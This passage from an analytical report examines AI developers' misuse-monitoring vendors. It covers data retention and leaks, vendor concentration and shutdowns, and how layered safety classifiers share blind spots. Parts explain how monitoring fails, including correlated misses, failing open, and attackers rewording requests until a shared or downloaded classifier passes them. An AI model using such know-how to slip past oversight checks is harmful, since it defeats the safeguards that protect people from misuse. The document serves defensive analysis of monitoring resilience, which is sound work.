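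Discord said its vendor had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages. A service may delete a document soon after an automatic check, but a user who disputes the result may have to send the document to a support desk, where it can remain attached to the request. OpenAI also takes appeals by email and through a support desk, so it could accumulate similar documents.

Persona, which checks ages for OpenAI and is on Anthropic's list of vendors, left 2,456 files open to anyone on the internet, researchers found in February 2026. The files described 269 possible checks, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for bad press in 14 categories, according to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026). Persona says the files came from an isolated test system and held no personal data. Its chief executive, Rick Song, told Gioino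 that they were uncompressed versions of code already on every user's device, and that the company had not considered the exposure a major vulnerability.

If Persona's account is right, the leak revealed only which checks its software can run. That list helps a fraudster prepare, but much less than knowing the score at which each check fails. A leak of the user records Persona holds would be far worse. According to Malwarebytes, Persona can keep faces, government ID numbers and device details for up to three years, although Persona says its clients control deletion.

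### Access to a restricted model

In April 2026 Anthropic gave roughly fifty organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company had withheld it from general release. A small group of outsiders gained access to it on the day of the announcement, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or beyond that environment.

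According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Neither article describes the contractor as a monitoring vendor, but companies that test a model's safeguards may need similar access, sometimes before release or with protections switched off.

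David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos and that a leak "was bound to happen". If each of n people has a probability p of leaking something in a year, and they act independently, the probability of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 3,000 people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking data in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 95 percent. By the same formula, the nearly 800 reviewers needed to read every flag in the earlier example would have a 55 percent chance of a leak each year. If a model screens the flags first and people spend ten minutes on each one that remains, about 73 reviewers are enough, and the chance falls to 7 percent. If workers recruit one another, as the complaint against TaskUs alleges, leaks would be less frequent than the formula implies but larger.

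### Limiting what vendors see and keep

The number of conversations a vendor holds is the number it receives each day times the number of days it keeps them. A service with 100 million conversations a day that kept everything for 30 days would hold 3 billion. If it sent a contractor only the 1,855 flags a day that remain after model screening, the contractor would hold about 56,000 after 30 days, or fewer than 2,000 if it deleted them daily. OpenAI's rule that the outside platform keeps samples only during the review is valuable because it limits this accumulation.

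Courts can override promises to delete data. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, whose prompts and answers it discards after processing.

Redaction removes names, phone numbers and other identifying details before anyone reads the text. OpenAI's redaction model, Privacy Filter, found 98 percent of the personal details in a standard test. At that rate, if misses were independent, it would leave at least one detail visible in about 18 percent of conversations that contained ten. It can also do much worse on unfamiliar material. In one specialised test, a score that penalises both missed details and wrongly hidden text rose from 54 to 96 percent after extra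 training.

Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations to improve the model saw users' personal details. This work is separate from safety review. OpenAI first runs a version of Privacy Filter on the conversations and hides usernames, but some came with a summary of what ChatGPT remembered about the user, which could include where the person might live.

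Redacting user data before a vendor reviews it can hide evidence. If a filter removes a phone number from a swindler's messages, the reviewer can't match it to a tip from a phone company. A threat against a named person also looks less serious without the name.

Supervised workstations don't prevent photographs like those taken at TaskUs, so vendors also have to keep phones out of the room. Anthropic logs each time a reviewer opens a retained conversation, and reviewers cannot alter the log. Such logs are more useful for catching dishonest support agents than dishonest reviewers. Coinbase could say that contractors had opened records "without business need", but a reviewer who photographs 180 conversations in a day may have opened only the 180 that the job required.

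### Monitoring without human readers

Software can also monitor conversations without showing them to anyone outside the customer's company. Until recently this meant checking each request and then discarding it. That can miss attacks like the one described in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in which an attacker sends hundreds of variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work.

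Anthropic's new 30-day retention rule for its most capable models applies even to business customers who previously had zero data retention, and many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5 because of it. Only a small group of approved reviewers can open the conversations that Anthropic's automated systems flag. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*.

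In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced an alternative called Private Safety Processing. The customer stores the prompts and answers itself, or OpenAI stores them under encryption keys that the customer controls. Software looks for patterns across related conversations. When it finds one, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert, which it can use to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer receives the full alert, can investigate in its own records, and may share conversations with OpenAI to support an appeal. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for human review because it has a legal duty to report such material.

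Anthropic then announced a similar system, which it opened for public testing in November. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how software checks a rolling window of the customer's traffic for signs of cyberattacks, work on biological weapons or stolen login details, and sends any flags directly to the customer.

| Arrangement | Where the conversations are | Who can read a flagged conversation |
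|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's default for business software | OpenAI, usually for up to 30 days | OpenAI's staff and contractors |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer's storage, or OpenAI's under the customer's keys | The customer |
| Anthropic's default for its most capable models | Anthropic or the cloud host, for at least 30 days | Approved reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all its options on | The customer's cloud storage | The customer |

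According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal applications until Anthropic's new system is ready for those customers. OpenAI can withdraw a customer's zero data retention for particular models, with written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. People may then read what OpenAI's classifiers flag.

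Outsiders cannot easily verify these systems. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that software still has to read the conversations even if employees can't, and that neither company had published an independent audit of its design. OpenAI has since published a technical white paper. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

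### What developers lose by sharing less

When OpenAI previewed its misuse-detection system, Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia told CBINEWS that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic's newer system also leaves the case with the customer, who therefore has to staff the alert queue.

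A large bank may review alerts better than a contractor because its security staff know what its employees are supposed to be working on. A small company may not read the alerts at all. If the customer is committing the fraud, the full alert goes to the person it is about. Both developers reduce that risk by limiting these arrangements to approved customers.

OpenAI can still act on the category and severity alone, but they are weak evidence. In the earlier example, slightly more than half of the flags would point to innocent users even after a second check. A reviewer who could read the conversations could clear many of these users. Without the text, OpenAI must either penalise some innocent customers or wait for customers to explain.

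A developer that can't read conversations also can't check a sample of unflagged ones to estimate its miss rate, or use them to train a better classifier. It also has more trouble combining signals from different companies. Suppose a swindler uses stolen logins at five companies that use OpenAI's models, so each company's records contain only a fifth of the messages. OpenAI could count five fraud alerts but couldn't tell that they all concern the same text about an overdue payment.

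Vendors can minimise data more easily in identity checks than in conversation reviews, where the text itself is the evidence. To check a user's age, a developer needs only a yes or no, so the vendor can delete the passport at once. The main drawback is that the vendor may no longer notice the same face or document being used to open dozens of accounts. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing does not cover consumer ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. When contractors read those users' conversations, the main protections are therefore still small samples, quick deletion and rooms without phones.

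## Vendor concentration and the sudden loss of a vendor

Anthropic uses Persona to verify users' identities. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Persona collects and holds each ID and selfie, and Anthropic views the records on Persona's platform when it needs them, for example to review an appeal. This leaves thieves one copy to target instead of two, but it also ties Anthropic to Persona, because a replacement vendor might have to ask the same users for their IDs again.

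### How concentration arises

This dependence tends to grow as a vendor succeeds. A fraud checker with more clients sees more stolen cards, so its checks improve and attract further clients. PitchBook's *AI Propels Next Phase of Cybersecurity Investment* (2025) puts cybersecurity vendors' customer retention above 90 percent, and attributes this partly to their proprietary data and partly to the complexity and risk of replacing security software. If a vendor loses one client in ten each year, the average client stays for ten years.

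npm, a company that ran the main public library of JavaScript code, shows where switching costs come from. In January 2018, npm described the spam checks it had built with a vendor called Smyte. Software analysed code packages as users published them, flagged users with links to earlier spam, and posted the flags in a staff chat channel. A new vendor would have had to rebuild those connections without knowing which users Smyte had already linked to spam.

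Compliance demands also favour large vendors. Alice, which tests AI models and sells filters for them, holds SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two common information security certifications. Small vendors pay proportionally more for the audits, much as small American brokers did to comply with new rules. Many vendors have little money to spare. In *The Global RegTech Industry Benchmark Report*, Schizas, McKain and colleagues estimated that about half of regtech vendors had raised less than $1.6 million by 2018 and only 5 percent had raised more than $50 million. They expected that a shakeout might soon remove many of the smallest.

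Takeovers can speed up vendor concentration. Alice, then called ActiveFence, bought Spectrum Labs, a rival specialising in text moderation. A wave of deals for companies that protect AI models followed. Eight of the deals in Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* total more than $2.5 billion, though some of the prices are estimates. For example, Palo Alto Networks paid $650 million for Protect AI, and Check Point paid about $300 million for Lakera.

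Eight different buyers acquired those eight vendors, so the deals left clients with fewer suppliers only where the buyer already had a competing product. Check Point may be one such buyer, since Otto reports that it already sold a security service for generative AI. The other deals mainly changed who decides whether a service continues.

The danger of consolidation depends partly on what it replaces. In FinTech Global's *Is RegTech consolidation creating new platform risks?*, Robrecht Vander Haeghen of the regulatory reporting company Regnology argues that many small vendors could not afford good infrastructure and security, so their clients are safer with a larger one. Mike Lubansky of Red Oak, which sells compliance software, responds that a client who puts several controls on one platform can lose them all in one disruption. Both men work for companies with a commercial interest in the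 question. Lubansky makes a more useful point when he says that few firms check how easily they could replace each component, even when they examine a vendor's finances and security.

### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use, is the sum of the squares of every supplier's percentage share of the market. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Five vendors with 20 percent each score

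5 × 20² = 2,000

Now suppose three of the five run their checks on the same underlying AI model. If that model disappears or changes, all three are affected, so for this purpose they are one supplier with 60 percent:

60² + 20² + 20² = 4,400

The 2023 US merger guidelines class any market with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so even the first figure, 2,000, is high. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. At the second figure, 4,400, a client that appears to have a choice of five suppliers has the equivalent of 2.3. The chance that two randomly chosen clients depend on the same supplier is also 44 percent instead of 20.

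Persona publicly lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Groq as subcontractors for "data extraction and analysis", each for only some of Persona's services. An AI developer that buys an identity check from Persona could therefore be relying on a competitor's model, or on its own.

Persona also needs Amazon's and Google's clouds for every service, and OpenAI and Anthropic use both as well. If a cloud failure took down both the chatbot and the monitoring, there would be no conversations to monitor, so the greater danger is a failure that stops the monitoring but leaves the chatbot running.

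The index also does not measure how hard a supplier is to replace. A vendor with 10 percent of the market could be the only one with reviewers who read Amharic.

### Vendors that AI developers share

Nobody can calculate the index for AI misuse monitoring because vendors' market shares are not public, but some shared vendors are known. The clearest case is Persona, which Anthropic uses for identity checks. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* directs adults to Persona if the system has mistaken them for teenagers. Persona also estimates ages for the gaming platform Roblox, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. ThroughLine, which finds crisis helplines for users, works for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

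Alice may be more widely shared than either. Alice's *AI Security Reference* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Cohere and Black Forest Labs as customers, and a press release in TechIntelPro's *Alice Emerges as Safety Layer for AI and Social Platforms* (2026) claims that Alice has protected seven of the ten largest foundation models. These are a vendor's claims, and a customer may be buying something other than misuse monitoring. According to Alice's customer stories, Cohere bought threat data and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and Black Forest Labs bought red teaming.

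Thorn's classifier and hash matching check files users upload to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*. Cinder, which supplies OpenAI's review software, says in *Cinder*, a profile by the startup investor Y Combinator, that its customers include "frontier AI labs", but does not name them there.

Published sub-processor lists miss much of this concentration because they omit some of the most widely shared vendors. Neither Persona nor Thorn appears in OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (2026). Alice is not on the Anthropic list that ConductAtlas archived in July 2026, perhaps because a red-teaming firm may never see customer data.

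The lists do show that TaskUs and Accenture both process OpenAI's data in the Philippines, though Accenture also does so in the United States and Canada. If a storm like the one Blackwell's participant remembered cut power to both Philippine sites, having two contractors would help OpenAI only to the extent that Accenture's North American staff could take on the work.

### Smyte's half-hour notice

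Smyte was a San Francisco startup that sold software to detect spam, abuse and fraud, and npm relied on it. On June 21, 2018, Twitter announced that it was buying the company. Laurie Voss, a co-founder of npm, wrote that day that Smyte had told npm of the takeover at 6 a.m. and shut down its service 30 minutes later. The shutdown stopped npm's users from publishing packages and new users from registering. 9to5Mac (2018) reported that some of Smyte's customers had multi-year contracts and that Twitter was phoning customers to match them with other providers.

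Shnidman counts dozens of affected clients in *Smyte Leaves Customers in the Lurch*, including Zendesk, Indiegogo and Meetup. Mike Montano, a Twitter vice-president, said the company had found problems while examining Smyte before the purchase and concluded that it could not keep collecting data from Smyte's customers and still meet its own standards. Twitter had earlier said it had a transition plan, according to The Daily Swig, and later admitted it could have given customers better notice. Sift, which now checks for fraud at Anthropic, soon advertised to the affected clients.

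npm's outage probably happened because its software waited for Smyte's answer before accepting a package or a new user. Engineers call this failing closed. A service that fails open carries on without the check, so its users notice nothing and neither, perhaps, does its staff. Consider the chatbot in the earlier example, whose classifier catches 950 cases of misuse a day. If it failed open and needed a month to install a replacement, about 28,500 cases that the classifier would have caught would get through. A developer under commercial pressure is likely to choose this option, because failing closed would shut the chatbot.

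### The closure of Perspective API

Google's Jigsaw unit is closing Perspective, its free service for scoring toxic comments, in a much more orderly way. In Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says the service will run until December 31, 2026, and that it stopped taking access requests in February. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. It offers no direct help with moving to another service, but notes that others have built tools inspired by Perspective.

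Newspapers and forums were the first to use Perspective, and AI developers later adopted it too. Lucy Vasserman, who led the product, said in 2023 that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to measure how toxic their models' output was and to reduce harmful material in training data (Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*). In the standard test, a developer had its model complete sentences whose openings were chosen to provoke toxic output, then sent the results to Perspective for scoring. This was testing, not live monitoring, and it is unclear whether these companies still use Perspective.

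The closure therefore removes a way to compare models as well as a filter. Once the service stops, nobody can score a new model exactly as Perspective scored the old ones, so an apparent improvement might come from the change of scoring tool. A developer can avoid this only by scoring the same large sample with both Perspective and its replacement while both still run.

Sites that use Perspective as a filter face a more immediate change. At the false positive rates that the 2024 audit of hate speech classifiers found for more explicit comments, a site with a million harmless comments a day would go from 33,000 false flags to 75,000 if it switched to Amazon's service, or 204,000 with Microsoft's. The site would need to set new thresholds, and possibly add reviewers, before switching to either.

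### When the client causes the loss

The 2025 break between Thorn and its client X, formerly Twitter, started on X's side. X had told Canadian members of parliament about a new partnership with Thorn to improve its detection of child abuse material, according to openparliament.ca. NBC News, quoted in Techdirt's *Musk’s ‘Priority #1’ Disaster*, reported that Thorn later ended the contract because X had stopped paying recent invoices. X said it was moving towards its own technology. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* says that X cut ties.

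The same investigation found that posts advertising abuse material had multiplied under some hashtags. This increase can't be attributed to the lost contract, because Thorn's account manager did not know whether X had ever fully used the product. If it had not, X may have lost very little protection when the contract ended. When a company names a vendor in its public statements, this proves that it signed a contract but not that it used the software.

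The same thing could happen at an AI startup that runs short of money. Its product stops if it doesn't pay the company that hosts its model but keeps running if it doesn't pay for monitoring, so the monitoring bill is the safer one to leave unpaid.

### When large clients leave

A vendor can also fail because its biggest clients leave. Logically, a British company founded in 2017, combined human fact-checkers with software and worked for Meta and TikTok. Both stopped working with it. After laying off dozens of people, Logically went through a "pre-pack" administration in July 2025, an insolvency procedure in which a company arranges the sale of its business before administrators take charge. A firm run by one of its former directors bought the technology and brand. A spokesperson said the sale kept more than 50 jobs and ensured continuity for all customers, according to UKTN's *AI fact-checker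 Logically sold off in administration deal* (2025). A source quoted by BusinessCloud said fact-checking with platforms "was not an attractive business".

A vendor's service can continue uninterrupted on the day the vendor is sold and still change later. Net Influencer reports that content moderation budgets grew from 2016 to 2023 and then shrank, and that Logically has since turned towards the online creator business. A government department that had hired Logically to track disinformation could have kept its contract and still found the company focused on other work.

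Clients of the vendors that serve AI developers run a similar risk. *The Software Firms OpenAI Works With; o1's Deception* (Palazzolo) reports that Cinder had raised only $14 million when OpenAI first disclosed that it was a supplier. If OpenAI accounts for much of Cinder's income and then builds its own review software, the lost revenue could hurt every smaller company that uses Cinder. Those companies would struggle to predict this because vendors rarely disclose how much of their revenue comes from one client.

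Developers may also buy the vendors. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would acquire Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications. OpenAI said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used Promptfoo's tools. It promised to keep the software open source and keep supporting existing customers, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. Smyte's customers were treated far worse, but the deal still leaves companies that build on rival models using a testing tool that OpenAI owns. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that other AI companies were making similar purchases that month.

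### How finance regulates critical suppliers

The European Union has the most developed rules on this problem, in its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and others since January 2025. Each firm must manage its own suppliers, and EU authorities directly oversee the suppliers the whole sector depends on.

Firms must keep a register of their information technology contracts. Before buying a service that supports a critical or important function, a firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace. It must also have a documented and tested exit plan that identifies alternatives and shows how it would move its data and work without disrupting its business. The contract must require the supplier to keep the service running during a transition period.

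At the second level, the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and markets, use the registers to identify critical suppliers. They consider how much harm a large failure would do, how important the dependent firms are, whether those firms use the supplier for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. Suppliers can respond before a final decision (ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The authorities published the first list of 19 suppliers in November 2025 (Morgan Lewis' *DORA*, 2025). It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom (PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*). Each listed supplier has one of the three authorities as its lead overseer (RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical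 ICT third-party providers under DORA?*).

Designation only means that someone examines how the cloud suppliers manage their risks. It doesn't reduce concentration, since a bank can still use the same three clouds as every other bank.

The registers would be the most useful part to copy for AI. If developers had to report their monitoring vendors to a regulator, the regulator could see which developers rely on which vendors, which the published lists don't show. Direct oversight would transfer less well, because the most important suppliers for misuse monitoring may be startups too small to attract it. The required transition period addresses the problem in the Smyte case, but only partly. Smyte's clients had multi-year contracts, and Twitter cut them off anyway. A contract lets the client claim compensation, but the checks stay off in the meantime.

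AI developers can adopt exit plans without waiting for a law to require them. They can keep their own copies of reviewers' decisions, thresholds and test cases, so that a new vendor does not start from nothing. They can also deliberately block the connection to a vendor for an hour to see what happens. Such a test would have shown npm that nobody could publish a package without Smyte.

### What backups cost and when they work

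The most direct backup is a second vendor. Suppose the first has a 5 percent chance of vanishing overnight in any year and installing a replacement takes 90 days. On average, the client would go without monitoring for 4.5 days a year. A second vendor that is already connected might cut the gap to one day, saving an average of about 4.45 days a year. At the $300,000 a year that each of ten clients paid for a shared classifier in the earlier example, each day saved would cost about $67,000.

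A second vendor is better value for chatbots with more traffic. For the chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, it would catch about 4,200 extra cases of misuse a year on average, at $71 each. For a chatbot with a hundredth of that traffic, it would catch 42 for the same total price, at about $7,100 each. Small developers, which rely most on vendors, therefore benefit least from a second one.

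A client could pay less by connecting a second vendor but sending it only a sample of conversations. If a chatbot with a million daily conversations sent 1 percent of them, the second vendor would score 10,000 a day, enough to set a threshold that produces a manageable number of flags. But the sample would contain a real case of misuse only about once every ten days, so the client would learn almost nothing about what the second vendor misses.

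Source-code escrow is cheaper. An independent party holds a copy of the vendor's software and releases it to clients if the vendor fails. Regnology offers this, with release in the event of "a full company failure". The four exits show that this condition is narrow.

| Exit | Second vendor already connected | Source code in escrow | Open tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyte | Checks continue | Helps only if a takeover triggers release | Replaces the software but not the knowledge of past spammers |
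| Perspective | Less urgent, given the notice | No release, because Google has not failed | A copy keeps old scores repeatable |
| Thorn and X | Works only if the client pays | No release, because the client stopped paying | Works without a contract, but still needs lists of known images |
| Logically | Helps if the new owner changes the service | Little use, because a buyer took over | Does not replace fact-checkers |

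Even when a client receives a vendor's code through escrow, a classifier is of little use without its trained weights, and it soon becomes outdated without new examples and people to label them. Escrow also cannot replace the signals pooled from other clients or the reviewers at a firm like TaskUs.

Open tools avoid the question of release, because anyone can keep a copy that no new owner can switch off. The non-profit Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST) launched in Paris in 2025 to develop such tools, with $27 million from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer* begins its account of ROOST with the Smyte shutdown.

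Even if the software is free, a developer that adopts an open classifier has to host it, update it and find someone to fix it when it breaks at night. That is much of the work it would have paid a vendor to do. Scammers can also download the classifier and reword a payment reminder until it passes, before sending it to the chatbot. The $27 million would pay for ten classifiers like the one in the earlier example, at $2 million a year each, for about 16 months. After that, ROOST would depend on further donations, and several of its first donors are the large companies whose purchases and closures it exists to guard against.

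## When one error spreads across layers and developers

A second vendor protects a developer against losing the first, but it adds little protection against misuse that both vendors miss. The checks that one developer runs can miss the same misuse, and so can several developers that buy from the same vendor. The risk in these two cases has to be calculated separately, because shared misses always weaken one developer's defences, but across several developers they can make it harder for an attacker to find a gap.

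### Two checks at one developer

Suppose a developer runs every conversation through two classifiers and investigates whatever either of them flags. Misuse gets through only if both miss it. If each misses a share p of misuse, and r is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss the same case is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The correlation is 0 when a miss by one classifier doesn't change the other's chance of missing, and 1 when they always miss the same cases. With p at 5 percent, independent classifiers both miss 0.25 percent of misuse. At a correlation of 0.5 they both miss 2.6 percent, about ten times as much. For the earlier chatbot with 1,000 cases of misuse a day, that means 26 missed cases instead of two or three. One classifier alone would miss 50, so the second is still worth having, but it removes about half of the misses, not the 95 percent the developer may have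 expected.

Correlation does even more damage when errors are rare. Suppose the developer uses the second classifier to confirm the first one's flags, so a harmless conversation reaches a reviewer only if both wrongly flag it. The same formula applies to these false flags. If each classifier wrongly flags 0.1 percent of 100 million harmless conversations a day, independent classifiers would send reviewers about 100 of them. At a correlation of 0.5, they would send about 50,000.

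Adding more checks reduces risk much less when the checks share a weakness. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of safety techniques that each fail 1 percent of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that five of them all fail is one in ten billion. But if one attack in a thousand exploits something that all the techniques have in common, the chance that they all fail can't drop below one in a thousand, however many techniques the developer adds.

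### How much real checks overlap

The best recent measurement of shared misses comes from checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. Yang (*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, 2026) collected 560 actions that a check ought to block. Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, two Anthropic models, each missed 10.5 percent of them. If their errors were independent, both models would have missed the same action in 1.1 percent of cases, but this happened in 5.2 percent. By the formula above, the correlation between their errors is about 0.43.

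Pairing Opus with a different kind of check worked much better. A set of 174 fixed text patterns missed 13.4 percent of the actions by itself but only 1.3 percent when combined with Opus, about the rate expected if their errors were independent. Replacing one of the Anthropic models with another company's model made little difference.

Yang also measured how much an extra check added to groups of three models. Summed over the four possible groups, a fourth model caught 22 actions that the other three had missed, while the patterns caught 86. These figures count actions that a check only referred to a person as missed. If referrals count as catches, the gap narrows to 21 against 31. Expanding the set of patterns reduced its own misses by 20 percent but added nothing to the groups, because the models already caught the extra cases. A buyer therefore can't judge from a vendor's miss rate how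 much the vendor will add. A better test is to send the vendor the cases that the buyer's existing checks missed.

Fixed patterns are not a general solution. They missed 53 percent on an unfamiliar set of actions and would be useless against the swindler's polite payment reminders. Yang's tests also didn't include anyone trying to evade the checks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) studied attackers who adapt in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* and found that estimates based on measuring each safeguard separately understated how much got past all of them combined.

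Buying from different companies may reduce correlation without reducing shared errors much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models judged factual claims. With one kind of probe on the models' activations, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly. The first term of the formula explains this, because a partner from another family may make more errors, which can cancel the gain from lower correlation.

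The same study describes a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models each accept a claim and also its opposite, they must both be wrong about one of them. This test caught between 30 and 78 percent of the false claims that both models in a pair accepted in their text answers. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, since those look like ordinary agreement. A developer could adapt the test by asking two classifiers whether a conversation breaks a policy, and then separately whether it complies.

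Larger panels have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. With n models and an average correlation r, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent votes. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are worth 2.2, and no number of extra models could raise that above 2.6. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people disagreed about many of the questions, so some of the shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings. Misuse review has plenty of such cases too.

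Correlations between the errors of pairs of models are not enough to determine how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models got the same 17 problems wrong. That is 5.2 percent of the problems, more than twice the 2.3 percent predicted by a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations. A developer with three or more checks therefore has to count the cases that get past all of them.

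More accurate models may not reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. On another, the rates were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

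These percentages are not values of r. When two classifiers that each choose between the same two verdicts are both wrong, they always give the same wrong verdict, so the important figure for misuse is how often both are wrong at once. Kim and colleagues' results are better evidence that models share blind spots than of how large those blind spots are for misuse.

Evidence about dedicated safety classifiers is thinner, but some of them miss so much that their misses must overlap. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Microsoft's service missed 64 percent of the largely machine-written hateful statements and Perspective missed 75 percent, so at least 39 percent must have gotten past both. The services also shared some weaknesses. The word "lucky" was among the five words that contributed most to misses at OpenAI, Google and Perspective, and the word "gay" was among the main causes of false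 flags at four of the five services.

In *Safety-Flag*, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 percent of harmful items and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2 percent. Used together, they would miss 17 percent if their errors were independent, and 34.5 percent if ShieldGemma also missed everything Llama Guard 3 missed. The 5 percent miss rate in the examples here is therefore optimistic. Human reviewers could add a different kind of judgement, but not if they get their answers from a chatbot.

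### Four developers and one vendor

Now suppose that an attacker sends the same harmful request to four developers, each with a miss rate of 5 percent. If each has its own classifier and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one lets the request through is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5 percent

If all four developers use the same vendor's classifier with the same threshold, they all give the same verdict. The chance that at least one misses the request is then only 5 percent, lower than if their errors were independent. But the chance that all four miss it is one in 20, compared with 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000, if their errors were independent.

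| How the four developers' errors are related | Correlation between any two | At least one misses | All four miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 18.5% | 0.0006% |
| Half of requests get one shared verdict, the rest get independent verdicts | 0.5 | 11.8% | 2.5% |
| Most requests are easy to catch and a few are very hard | 0.5 | 10.1% | 1.4% |
| Identical | 1 | 5% | 5% |

The two middle rows have the same correlation but different results, which illustrates Chen's point about groups. The third row assumes that each request has its own chance of getting past any classifier, drawn from a beta distribution. In all four rows, an average of 0.2 developers miss each request, so sharing a vendor doesn't change the total number of misses but concentrates them on fewer requests.

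A shared vendor can therefore help against an attacker who needs only one model and is willing to try several, such as the swindler, since any chatbot can write a payment reminder. It does harm when the damage grows with the number of developers that fail, for instance when an influence campaign needs more text than one service will produce for it. It also does harm when developers rely on each other for warnings. If their errors are independent, at least one of the four almost always catches the request and can alert the others, as Meta alerted OpenAI. With identical errors, one request in 20 gets past all four, so none of them can warn the others.

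The calculation assumes that all four developers have the same miss rate, rely on the classifier alone and don't share bans, and that the attacker tries the same wording once at each. Real attackers reword their requests. If an attacker tries 20 versions, each with an independent chance of getting through, at least one gets past a shared classifier 64 percent of the time. With four independent classifiers, the attacker has 80 chances and gets through at least once 98 percent of the time. The shared vendor still looks better on that measure, but any wording that gets past its classifier works at all four developers, and the attacker can practise at whichever is slowest to ban accounts.

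Developers that share a vendor usually have other checks, so the middle rows are probably more realistic than the last row. The vendors that AI developers are known to share mostly do other work, and there is little public evidence of how many developers use the same classifier for live conversations.

Buying the shared classifier may be sensible for each developer even if it makes them more likely to all miss the same misuse. Suppose four developers' own classifiers each miss 8 percent of misuse, independently of one another, and the vendor's misses 5 percent. Each developer would catch more misuse by switching, but the chance that all four miss the same request would rise from about one in 24,000 to one in 20.

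Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved a related result about hiring. "Algorithmic monoculture" means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates, and each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. Under certain conditions, both firms rationally choose the algorithm, yet they would hire better people on average if both used their own judgement. This is because the firm that hires second has to take the next name on the shared list, when its own ranking would give it a fresh opinion about who is best among the remaining candidates.

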